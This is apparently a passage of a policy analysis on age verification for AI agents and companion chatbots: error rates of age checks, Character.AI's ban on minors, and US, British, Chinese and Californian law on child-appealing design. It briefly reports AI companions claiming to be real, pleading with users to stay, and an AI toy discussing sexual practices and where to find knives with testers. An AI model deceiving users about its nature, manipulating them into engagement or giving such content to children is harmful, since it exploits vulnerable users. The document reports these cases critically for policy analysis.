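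Kentucky also alleges that the product "preys upon children's inability to distinguish between real and artificial" friends. But the experiments with robots suggest that children can know a machine has no feelings and still like it. So a court could reject the state's theory and still conclude that the company took advantage of children's attachment to characters they knew were artificial. The state has a stronger point about deception, since testers found that companions often claimed to be real.

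Character.AI has responded to its critics mainly by restricting minors' access. Its head of safety engineering, Deniz Demir, told Axios that the company moves users it suspects are under 18 to a restricted version until they verify their age. In November 2025 it also stopped offering open-ended chat to minors, though Kentucky alleges that they can get around this by entering a false birthdate.

Kentucky is asking for a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits from the alleged violations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. No court appears to have ruled on whether the state's allegations are true. If the case continues, the state could demand internal records of which characters minors opened, how long they stayed and what the company knew about their ages. Those records could show whether minors chose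 cute characters more often than adults did in the same app.

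## What age checks do and do not achieve

An age limit such as Muse's keeps out only the minors its age check stops. Any age check can mistakenly admit minors or block adults, and a company often can't reduce one kind of mistake without making more of the other.

### How the checks work

With self-declaration, the product asks users to enter a date of birth or tick a box, and admits anyone who claims to be old enough. This barely intrudes on privacy and lets in every adult who answers truthfully, but it stops only the minors who admit their age. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Some of these children did not have to give a false age.

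The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* (2025) describes four steps in facial age estimation. The user takes a selfie, and software trained on photographs of people of known age analyses features such as skin texture and bone structure. The company running the check then tells the product whether the user seems old enough, and deletes the image. The software does not need to know who the user is. Some systems do all of this on the user's phone, but others send the image to a server, and the user has to trust the company to delete it. Biometric Update quotes a warning in the trial's preliminary findings that some companies were building tools to let police, regulators or coroners retrace a person's age checks.

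Age estimates are often wrong by two or three years, so careful providers add a buffer. In the trial's example for an 18+ product, anyone who looks 21 or over gets in, anyone who looks under 15 does not, and everyone in between has to prove their age another way.

Prediction from behaviour, which the Australian Government calls age inference, relies on information a company already has, such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active. A model uses this information to predict age, and the company restricts the accounts of suspected minors, who can usually appeal. Most adults don't have to take a selfie, but the company has to analyse everyone's behaviour to find the minors. It may also mistake a teacher who often writes about homework for a pupil. A new account provides little to analyse, so a child may use the product for some time before being detected. Muse would have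 plenty of data on anyone who let it read their email, but few of those people would expect Meta to use their email to guess their age.

In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence. Software looks for signs of forgery and reads the date of birth, and a selfie is used to check whether the document belongs to the user. This should be the most accurate method near an age limit, because it uses a recorded date instead of an estimate. It also collects the most sensitive information. In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform, disclosed that a breach at a supplier might have exposed ID photographs of about 70,000 users, including people who had appealed against a decision about their age. Adults without such documents can't pass. According to the Australian trial, Indigenous people, recent migrants and young people are less likely than others to have official ID.

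App stores and devices can also supply a user's age range. A parent enters a child's age when setting up a phone or an app-store account. When the child opens an app, the app requests an age range and receives an answer such as "under 13", without a birthday. Apple and Google have both built such systems. Families don't have to give the same details to dozens of companies, but every app then depends on what Apple or Google has recorded. If the parent never entered an age, or the child is using the parent's phone, the age range is missing or wrong. According to Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, participating companies sometimes used device settings and parental controls to support an age estimate, but did not treat them as authoritative.

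Parents also can't restrict AI use they don't know about. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but the figure based on parents' answers was 26%.

### Two kinds of error

An age check gives a "positive" when it judges someone old enough, so its false positive rate is the share of minors it wrongly passes, and its false negative rate is the share of adults it wrongly stops. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, breaks both rates down by exact age, because a check that rarely passes 13-year-olds may often pass 17-year-olds.

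In a hypothetical example, 1,000,000 people apply to use an adults-only agent, and 100,000 of them are minors. The age check lets through 5% of the minors and blocks 3% of the adults.

| | Passed | Stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 873,000 | 27,000 | 900,000 |
| Minors | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 878,000 | 122,000 | 1,000,000 |

The company can truthfully say that more than 99% of its users are adults, but campaigners can still object that it has let in 5,000 minors. Adults also have grounds for complaint. The check wrongly stopped only 3% of them, but they outnumber minors nine to one, so they make up 22% of the people it stopped.

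Most of the 27,000 adults could still get in if the company offered them a document check. If 90% of them passed it, 2,700 would remain shut out. But the 95,000 minors could take the check too, and if it wrongly passed 1% of them, another 950 would get in.

The 5% covers only the check's own mistakes. If another 10% of the minors deliberately evaded it, 10,000 more would get in, tripling the total. A laboratory test of accuracy can therefore make an age check look much more effective than it is in practice.

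The example also shows that a product's design still matters when its age gate lets some minors through. Suppose a mascot doubles the number of minors who apply, from 100,000 to 200,000, and has no effect on adults. The mascot would add 100,000 underage users without a gate and 5,000 with this one. The company is right that the gate removes most of the mascot's effect, but the number of minors using the product still doubles, from 5,000 to 10,000.

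### Accuracy near the age limit

Australia's trial ran about 28,000 tests on facial images, mostly of school students. The best systems' age estimates were off by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. The detailed results are for age gates at 13 and 16 rather than 18. The table shows how six companies' systems did at the 16+ gate, apparently without a buffer.

| True age | Error | Share of people that age |
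|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | Wrongly passed | 25% |
| 13 | Wrongly passed | 38% |
| 14 | Wrongly passed | 59% |
| 15 | Wrongly passed | 73% |
| 16 | Wrongly stopped | 14% |
| 17 | Wrongly stopped | 9% |
| 18 | Wrongly stopped | 2% |

These gates were poor at keeping out 14- and 15-year-olds. Most of the errors were in the same direction, which suggests that the systems tended to overestimate teenagers' ages. The trial left out two companies whose systems consistently did badly at this gate, and including them would probably have made the results worse. The trial's figures need some caution, because the text gives the share of 16-year-olds wrongly stopped as 8.5%, while the table gives 13.9%.

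A buffer above the minimum age would help a great deal. According to the trial, a product for people over 16 would need to set its threshold at 19 or above to be reliable. For an 18+ product, the rate at which minors are wrongly passed approaches zero only when the estimated age reaches 21 or 22.

The Australian Government announced that the trial had found age assurance effective in protecting young people. For facial estimation without a buffer, this claim is hard to reconcile with the figures for 15-year-olds. The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, objects that the trial's team appointed its only peer reviewer. The Age Check Certification Scheme, which ran the trial, also certifies age checks as a business. Both are reasons to be wary of the trial's favourable conclusions. They are weaker reasons to doubt its unfavourable numbers, because an organisation with a stake in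 the industry has little reason to exaggerate the failures.

Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues at NIST (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, tested companies' age-estimation software on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. They tested a rule called Challenge-25, under which people judged to be 25 or over pass and everyone else needs a further check. Among the 33 algorithms the report covered by August 2025, the best passed 1.9% of the 17-year-olds in the immigration-office photographs, the median passed 7.8%, and the worst passed 52%.

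| Algorithm's developer | 17-year-olds passed at 25 | Adults sent to a further check at 25 | 17-year-olds passed at 28 | Adults sent to a further check at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1.9% | 14.0% | 0.7% | 19.4% |
| Yoti | 6.7% | 9.2% | 1.9% | 15.2% |
| Viante.AI | 37.3% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 10.5% |

Raising the threshold from 25 to 28 protects more minors and inconveniences more adults, whichever software a company chooses. But the choice of software matters at least as much as the threshold. Viante.AI's algorithm inconvenienced the fewest adults mainly because it overestimated many young people's ages.

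The figures for adults give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, but the further checks fall almost entirely on young adults. Even a perfect estimator with a threshold of 25 would send 13% of these adults to a further check, because that is the share aged 18 to 24. Young adults are likely to be among the keenest users of an AI agent, so a real product would probably have to check a larger share of its customers.

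Newer software has not removed the problem. In NIST's May 2026 update, the lowest false positive rate under Challenge-25 was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The article does not give the ages covered by that figure, so the figure may not be comparable with the 1.9% for 17-year-olds.

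A single error rate also hides differences between groups. Yoti's newest algorithm in the August 2025 report passed 2% of 17-year-old boys born in East Asia but 12% of 17-year-old girls born there. Most of the algorithms passed more girls than boys. In the Australian trial, the average error was 3.0 years for people with the darkest skin and about 2.6 for everyone else. The trial's report described that gap as acceptable, but too few Indigenous people took part to show much about accuracy for them.

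Repeating an age check would not correct every mistake. Hanaoka and colleagues ran age-estimation software on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. The first six algorithms they tested all overestimated his age, often by about five years throughout the period. Software that estimates a 16-year-old's age as 21 may therefore make the same error on every check.

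NIST tested the software on photographs that officials had taken, and it generally did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings than on pictures from immigration offices. A selfie taken in a dim bedroom could be harder still. The tests also did not measure deliberate evasion, so their results are closer to the best that facial age estimation can do than to its average performance.

### Character.AI's ban and OpenAI's predictions

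Character.AI, the best-known company to have shut minors out of conversations with its characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for anyone under 18, according to Fortune (2025). It first limited minors to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit until their access ended on November 25. In the announcement, the company referred to questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", K-12 Dive reports. It was therefore acknowledging that the conversations themselves might be a problem, and not only sexual or violent replies.

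Character.AI used an in-house model alongside outside tools such as Persona to check users' ages, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. If these did not settle a user's age, the company could fall back on a facial check or government ID, according to TechBriefly (2025). Child-safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about whether the age checks would work.

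It is hard to know how many minors the ban affected. Character.AI said at the time that fewer than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users had given an age under 18. That figure excluded minors who had claimed to be adults, the group the new checks were most needed to find.

Character.AI's ban stopped minors from having conversations with its characters but still let them make videos and stories with them. The share of teenagers who stayed could suggest whether the conversations had been the main attraction or the characters' looks and stories had an appeal of their own, though some teenagers might have left only to follow their friends. Character.AI does not appear to have published figures that would show whether most stayed or left.

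Character.AI's bankruptcy filing in October 2026 is poor evidence about the age gate too, because the company could have failed for several reasons. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It faced lawsuits and high costs, and Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that it was still burning through cash after making its product worse. Losing children may also have contributed, since Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls that the service was extremely popular with them from its earliest days.

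OpenAI gives minors a different version of its product instead of turning them away. In January 2026 it began predicting ChatGPT users' ages from signals such as the age of the account, the times of day it was active and the user's stated age. Users classified as minors get more protection from sexual role-play, graphic violence and material about self-harm. Adults misclassified as minors can restore full access by proving their age, for instance with a selfie. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026).

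This approach makes errors less serious. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager loses some features for a while, whereas an adults-only product would lose the customer. This makes it easier for OpenAI to treat users as minors when their age is in doubt. Teenagers also have less reason to lie about their age if the honest answer still gets them a useful product. But OpenAI gave no error rates when it launched the system, so its announcement didn't show how many minors the system would miss.

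### Results in Australia and Britain

On December 10, 2025, Australia began requiring large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. In January 2026 the government announced that the platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so many of these must have been second accounts or inactive ones. The platforms acted on a large scale, but the figure doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, because a child who loses one account may open another.

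Some children looked for alternatives. Australia's eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said in January that downloads of other apps had risen sharply when the rule took effect but that use of them had not. This finding covers only the first few weeks, and use could still grow, because a new social app has little value to a teenager until friends have joined it.

An AI companion can talk to a child even when the child's friends are all somewhere else. Australia's social media rule does not cover standalone chatbots, so some children who lost their accounts could have turned to one. The same may happen in the European Union. Galissaire notes that the European Commission's September 2026 proposal would set a minimum age for social media but treats chatbots and companions differently. No published figures appear to show whether closing social media to children increases their use of AI.

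Australia has separate rules for AI companions. Since March 2026, services whose chatbots can produce sexual material or encourage self-harm have had to check users' ages before giving access to such content. The duty applies whether or not the chatbot looks cute. To see whether the rules are working, eSafety could repeat the survey that found 2% of 10- to 17-year-olds had used a companion app intended for adults. Because so few had, each survey would need about 2,300 children to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1%.

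In Britain, sites that carry pornography have had to use strong age checks since July 25, 2025. That autumn, Aylo, which owns Pornhub, reported that Pornhub's British visitors had fallen by 77%. The regulator Ofcom reported that visits to all pornography sites fell by almost a third over the first three months. If both figures are roughly right, many of Pornhub's visitors went to other sites instead of giving up pornography. Aylo had an interest in saying so, because it complained that the rules favoured sites that ignored them, but Ofcom's smaller figure also supports this conclusion.

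Neither figure separates minors from adults, and adults who didn't want to show their face or ID could account for most of the fall. Some people also evaded the checks, so they disappeared from the count without changing their habits. The number of checks is no better a measure of success. Biometric Update reports that Yoti announced its billionth check in November 2025, but a company can carry out a billion checks without knowing how many of the people it passed were minors. The British figures are good evidence that strong checks change which sites people visit, but we can't learn much from them about how many children the checks protect.

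### What happens on either side of the gate

An age check does not make a child want a product less. A 12-year-old who sees Jolly in an advertisement will like the character just as much after being refused a Muse account. The child may give up, ask a parent, try again or choose a rival with a weaker age check. If the child chooses a rival, Meta's record improves, but the child may be no safer. If a mascot makes children want agents in general, a company with a strict age check could be sending them to companies with weaker ones.

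Shared accounts can let children past an age check that works perfectly, because a check at sign-up establishes only the age of the person who signs up. If a mother opens an account and her son uses it in the evenings, the age on record is still hers. Children often have the opportunity, since more than a third of the 9- to 12-year-old AI users in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey used AI on a shared family device. Predicting age from behaviour might catch some of this shared use, but a parent's tax questions mixed with a child's homework could easily look like the activity of one adult.

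Children could also get around an age check if a parent set up a companion device, such as the Muse Charm, and gave it to them, much as families shared the headsets for Horizon Worlds. The Charm's fingerprint sensor could help if it let only the verified adult use the agent, but not if that adult wanted the child to use it. The Charm's toy-like look might persuade a parent that it is harmless enough to give to a child, and tests on children alone would miss this effect of the cute design.

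An age gate also does nothing about attachment in the minors it admits. A 15-year-old who gets into an adults-only product meets the same affectionate persona that adults do, possibly with fewer safeguards than in a product for teenagers, because the company assumes all users are adults. If the company discovers the mistake months later, closing the account may cause distress. Adults in the four-week British trial reported some sadness when their conversations with a chatbot ended, and a lonely teenager who has confided in one for a year could be much more upset. Character.AI's gradual reduction of minors' chat time was a sensible precaution, regardless of how it had treated them before.

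### The case for a partial barrier

Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification and blanket bans are ineffective approaches carried over from social media. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, so that children don't lose useful tools.

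Age checks can be useful if they keep out most minors, even when some get through. Facial estimation works much better for younger children than for those near the age limit. Under Challenge-25, the Idemia algorithm that passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds passed only 0.1% of 14-year-olds. Shops sometimes sell alcohol to 17-year-olds, but few people conclude that they should stop asking for ID. Age checks can also help by causing delay, since a child who was only curious about a mascot may lose interest before finding a way in.

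How much harm an imperfect age check prevents depends on which minors it stops. Those who give up at the first refusal are probably the least interested in the product, and those who persist may include the loneliest, who want an AI's company most. A check that cut the number of minors by 90% could therefore cut the harm by much less. It could also cut the harm by more than 90%, if the children it stops are mostly the youngest and the youngest are the most easily hurt. Counts of blocked accounts don't show which of these is happening.

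The value of an age check also depends on what children use instead. Turning a minor away from Muse probably reduces the risk if they switch to a teenage version of ChatGPT, but may increase it if they find a companion app that asks only for a birthday. Ambrose's preferred safeguards would matter most for minors who get past the check, so they are better as an addition to it than as a substitute.

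## How the law judges whether a product appeals to children

Regulators must judge whether a product appeals to children without an experiment showing whether its design draws them in, so they rely on indirect evidence, which can include a cartoon character. American and British rules both count design as evidence but give different weight to a company's intentions, so an adults-only label can help a company a lot in one country and very little in the other.

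### The American factors

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a US federal law from 1998, requires online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The duty applies if the service is "directed to children" or its operator actually knows that a particular user is under 13.

To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC considers its subject matter, visual content, music, language and advertising, the ages of any models, and whether it has activities or celebrities that appeal to children. It also considers the use of animated characters, which the law firm Reed Smith counts among the FTC's traditional factors. A mascot can therefore count as evidence that a service is directed to children, whether or not children use it. The FTC also considers reliable evidence about who uses the service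 and who the operator meant to reach. None of these factors has a fixed weight.

The FTC amended its COPPA rule in April 2025. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025), the FTC will now also consider marketing plans, a company's statements to consumers and others, reviews, and the age of users on similar services. According to PPC Land, many businesses objected that such material was not "competent and reliable empirical evidence", and the FTC replied that it had already cited such material in complaints in earlier cases. The objection is fair for reviews, because a journalist can call a gadget childish without measuring how many children use it. Marketing plans are better evidence of what a company intended.

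The FTC has combined several kinds of evidence. In 2022 it alleged that Fortnite, a shooting game with a cartoonish style, was directed to children. It cited surveys of players and the sale of Fortnite toys, both of which are stronger evidence than the game's looks. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, agreed to pay $275 million to settle the privacy charges, so no court decided how strong the evidence was.

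### Mixed audiences and adults-only labels

Some services are directed to children under these factors but mainly serve other people. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes these "mixed audience" services as ones that also target adults or older teenagers. The FTC created the category in 2013 but defined it only in the new amendments, according to the National Law Review. The Federal Register's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) treats mixed audience services as a sub-category of child-directed services, so a company can't escape COPPA just by showing that most of its users are adults.

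A mixed-audience service can determine users' ages before it collects other personal information, and apply COPPA's protections only to those under 13. If it asks for an age, it must do so neutrally. A form that pre-fills an adult's birthday, or warns that under-13s can't enter, would encourage children to lie.

An adults-only label is a statement to consumers about the intended audience, so it counts in the company's favour, but it doesn't cancel the other factors. FTC guidance has said that a company may block children from a general-audience service but not from one directed to children, even if older people also use it. So a company whose product was plainly made for 8-year-olds couldn't avoid its duties by adding "18+" to the terms. The label helps most in borderline cases, where it may persuade the FTC that a service is for a general audience.

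Even a general-audience service has duties under COPPA once its operator knows that a user is under 13. In its *Complaint against Meta filed at FTC* (2025), Fairplay asked the agency to investigate Meta for knowingly letting such children into Horizon Worlds and collecting their data. Kelly Stonelake, a former marketing director for Horizon Worlds, supported the complaint. If Fairplay's allegation is right, Meta broke the law whether or not the cartoon figures appealed to children.

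COPPA doesn't protect a 15-year-old who confides in an agent, and it lets a company collect a younger child's data with a parent's consent. The FTC also dropped a proposal to restrict push notifications sent to children without parental consent, according to PRIVO, a company that sells privacy services. The amendment that made fingerprints, facial patterns and voiceprints personal information may be the more important one for a companion device with sensors like the Muse Charm's. Most companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with the amended rule.

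### The British tests

Britain's Children's Code covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use, including services not intended for them. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, has applied it since September 2021. The code sets standards for handling children's data, such as strong privacy settings by default.

Under the ICO's guidance, the code can cover an adults-only service if a significant number of children use it in practice. "Significant" means more than a negligible number, so children need not make up a large share of users. Relevant evidence includes data on current users, research, complaints, and design features that appeal to children, such as cartoons and animation. An operator can stay outside the code by effectively keeping children out.

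The Online Safety Act 2023 has a separate test for whether a service must protect children from harmful content. A company may conclude that children can't access its service only if it uses age verification or estimation and children normally can't get in. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, doesn't accept a typed birthday as an effective age check. Without an effective check, the company must consider whether a significant number of children use the service, or whether it is the kind of service likely to attract that many. The count of existing users must reflect who actually uses the service, whoever the company intended it for. Ofcom lists design that appeals to children among the signs that a service is likely to attract them.

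Parliament wrote the Act mainly for services that let users share content or search the internet, and Ofcom has explained that it doesn't cover some chatbots that only talk to one user. An agent that searches many websites for its user could count as a search service, but a companion that only chats might not. In February 2026 the British government announced that it would close this gap for illegal content.

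### Muse under both approaches

No regulator appears to have ruled on whether Muse appeals to children, so the table's entries are analysis based on the published tests.

| Evidence | American COPPA factors | British tests |
|---|---|---|
| Jolly, an animated character | Counts towards "directed to children" | Counts towards "likely to attract children" |
| The minimum age of 18 in Muse's terms | Evidence that Meta intended it for adults | Little weight without an effective age check |
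| Booking travel, meeting notes, paid subscriptions | Suggest an adult audience | Relevant only if they make children less likely to use it |
| Reviews that compare the products to toys | Expressly relevant | May support other evidence of appeal |
| Children's use of other chatbots | Relevant if the services are similar | Suggests children would want this one too |
| Minors' actual use of Muse | Relevant for under-13s | Potentially decisive for under-18s |

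Under COPPA, Meta has the better argument. Muse's main tasks are adult ones, Meta has aimed its publicity at adults, and a mascot is only one factor among many. The reviews could help either side. TechRadar wrote that Muse "looks more like a customizable toy" than a productivity assistant. Dellinger accused Meta of trying to "chibi-wash its image", a reference to the Japanese style of drawing small characters with big heads, but that complaint is about softening adults' opinion of Meta, not about attracting children.

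Which services the FTC counts as "similar" could matter more than the reviews. It would find many child users if it compared Muse with ChatGPT, since over half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot, but hardly any if it compared Muse with software for booking business travel. The amended rule doesn't specify how similar two services have to be.

The British tests are harder for Meta to satisfy because its intentions matter less. A free AI agent that can help with homework seems likely to attract more than a negligible number of teenagers, and Muse has been available in Britain since November. Unless Muse's age gate is effective, the Children's Code probably applies. Replacing Jolly with a plain icon would do little to change that.

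### Regulators and AI companions

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million in April 2025. Replika lets users create a virtual friend, partner or mentor. The Garante had ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023, after finding that the app asked for little more than a name, an email address and a gender. The regulator later concluded that Luka had no valid legal basis for processing users' data and an inadequate privacy policy. It also found that Luka had no age checks at the time of the 2023 order, although the company claimed to exclude minors, and that the checks it added later were still deficient. The Garante also opened a new investigation into how Luka trained its AI.

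The Garante fined Luka over its handling of data and its lack of age checks, so the case is a warning to any company that relies on an age limit in its terms. It is not a precedent against human-like design, because a plain chatbot with the same faults could have broken the same rules.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies develop and approve characters, make money from engagement, test for harm to children and enforce age limits. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. No findings appear to be public yet, but these studies can take years. The FTC began a similar study of social media and video companies in December 2020 and reported in September 2024. The companies' answers could contain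 internal research on which characters attract minors, which is the evidence outsiders most lack.

China's internet regulator addressed human-like AI more directly in its draft rules of December 2025, which covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally through text, pictures, sound or video. Under the draft, a provider had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. If it suspected a user was a minor, it had to switch the account to a mode for minors and allow an appeal. These duties depended on what the AI does, so the provider of a talking cartoon would have had to meet the same requirements as the provider of a faceless chatbot with the same manner.

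### California's chatbot laws

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing anthropomorphic features and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide.

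SB 243 gave extra protection to users an operator knew to be minors. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the operator had to tell these users that the chatbot was an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual material. An operator that never learned its users' ages could avoid all of these duties.

A second law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, removes much of that advantage. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, the same day he signed other bills, including a ban on "addictive" social media for teenagers (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Operators will have to establish every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Those that admit minors must assess risks before a release, submit to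 independent audits, and turn off lasting memory and push notifications by default. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties start on July 1.

An operator that identifies minors and excludes them has to meet only the age-check requirement and publish how it does so. An adults-only policy can therefore save a company a lot of work, but stating the policy in the terms of service is not enough. For chatbots used in a browser, proposed state regulations would reject age restrictions in the terms of service and users' own statements of their age, but would accept facial age estimation or government ID.

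For apps, the operator will mostly rely on an age range from the phone's operating system. So California may reject a birthday typed into a chatbot's website but accept one that somebody typed in when setting up the phone.

California's definition of a companion chatbot could cover Muse, though no state authority appears to have said whether it does. Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Muse remembers its users and permits sexual conversations, so Meta would struggle to argue that people use it only for productivity. The mascot, Jolly, would add to Muse's anthropomorphic features, but its memory and conversation would probably be enough on their own.

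### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require age checks and ban AI companions for minors nationwide. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in October 2025 with support from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Hawley's office, 2026).

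The committee changed the bill's definition of a companion, which originally covered chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship or emotional interaction. That wording could have led to arguments about the designer's purpose. The amended version, in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), covers chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction by persistently expressing affection for the user or engaging with the user's emotional disclosures. It also covers chatbots that do so by having a lasting persona and presenting themselves as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

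A mascot on an icon would not meet that definition. Jolly might if it presented itself as a fictional character and talked to users as a friend, but probably not if it only reported on flight bookings. The bill therefore targets a chatbot's persona and how it relates to users. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults, and entering a birth date would not be enough. Knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct could bring a fine of up to $250,000 per offence.

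The bill does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. In August 2026 another Senate committee advanced proposals on chatbots and addictive design that conflict with a weaker House package, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In November, senators hoped to pass online-safety measures through the annual defence bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes one such measure as part of that bill, but it concerns lawsuits over child sexual abuse, not AI companions.

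### California's pause on AI toys

The campaign against AI toys grew in November 2025, when the consumer group US PIRG published tests of several. One, a teddy bear called Kumma, discussed sexual practices with testers and explained where to find knives and matches. Its maker, FoloToy, temporarily withdrew it. The same month, Fairplay and more than 150 organisations and experts advised parents not to buy AI toys.

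Steve Padilla, the California state senator who wrote SB 243, then proposed a pause on selling AI toys. In *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, his office argues that such toys lack proper safeguards for the children they are marketed to. An analysis for the California Assembly quotes Padilla's argument that the pause would allow time to act and cites the death of Sewell Setzer. Setzer's case did not involve a toy, so it is weaker evidence than the tests of the toys themselves. The advocacy group Children Now sponsored the bill, and the California Retailers Association was among its opponents, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

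Newsom signed California's SB 867 on September 10, 2026. The bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans making or selling any toy that includes a companion chatbot. It has no start date, but under the state's constitution an ordinary law takes effect on the January 1 after its enactment if at least 90 days have passed by then. The ban therefore begins on January 1, 2027 and ends four years later.

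Under the law, a toy is any physical item that its maker or seller has "designed, marketed, or manufactured for use in play" by under-16s. The definition depends on whom the product is for, not on how it looks. A cuddly talking robot that a company designs for lonely adults and sells only to them would not count as a toy, but a plain plastic box would if the company marketed it as a plaything for 10-year-olds.

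An early draft of the bill from the California Senate (2025) covered products "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for play by children aged 12 or under. A later version raised the limit to under 18 before lawmakers settled on 16. The final text drops the reference to the manufacturer's intentions and adds marketing, which can be enough on its own for a product to qualify. A company's private claim that it had adults in mind should therefore count for less.

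A product's appearance could still be evidence of what it was designed for. Unlike the COPPA rule, SB 867 doesn't list factors for judges to consider. A California court might reason as American product-safety regulators do, although SB 867 doesn't require this. To decide whether something is a children's product, those regulators consider the manufacturer's label if it is reasonable, how the product is packaged and advertised, and whether consumers commonly see it as meant for children.

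On that approach, the Muse Charm is probably not a toy. Meta sells it to adults as a way to reach an agent that runs errands, and setting it up requires an adult's app. *When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026), a television report, describes the law as pausing sales to children under 16, but the law's text restricts sales by the kind of toy, not by who buys it. So an adult in California won't be able to buy a banned teddy bear, but this law would not stop a shop from selling a Charm to a 12-year-old. If Meta began advertising the Charm as a pet for children, its adults-only terms would not exempt it from the ban.

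### Whether to regulate design

Rules about design can protect minors whom an age check misses. If a persona doesn't plead with users to stay, a 14-year-old who entered a false birthday won't face that tactic either. A company also fully controls its own design, while how well its age gate works depends partly on what parents and children do.

There is more evidence for limiting expressions of affection towards minors than for banning round faces and rosy cheeks. Experiments have linked a relational style to attachment in adults, and most of the adolescents in the one comparable study preferred that style. No published experiment has shown that a mascot draws minors to an AI agent.

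A ban on cute mascots would also be hard to write. Cuteness depends on the viewer, and a rule that listed large eyes and chubby cheeks would cover many harmless characters but miss Ani. A broader rule against anything that appeals to children would cover bright colours and jokes. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* argues similarly that the toy ban could cover tutoring tools that use play. It was criticising a version that applied to under-18s. The final limit is 16, which is still higher than the limit of 12 in the first draft. The foundation also argues that a temporary ban only postpones the problem. That would be true if nobody used the four years to develop safety standards, and the law doesn't require anyone to do so.

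Adults have an interest in cute products as well. Some buy robot pets for company, while others like having a silly creature on their keys and don't need a practical reason for it. In 1957 the US Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law against selling the general public books unsuitable for young people, because it would have left adults with only what was fit for children. The objection to a cute agent is the reverse, that a product for adults looks too suitable for children, but a ban would restrict adults for the sake of minors in much the same way.

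American courts would probably examine such a ban closely. To restrict truthful advertising of a lawful product, a government has to show that the harm is real and that the restriction would materially reduce it. The lack of a mascot experiment would seriously weaken its case. The tobacco industry's agreement to give up cartoons is a weak precedent because it came from a settlement.

The number of different rules is another problem. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 American states this year, and Ambrose warns of a patchwork of laws that complicates compliance without protecting children. A large company like Meta can more easily afford to follow dozens of laws than a start-up.

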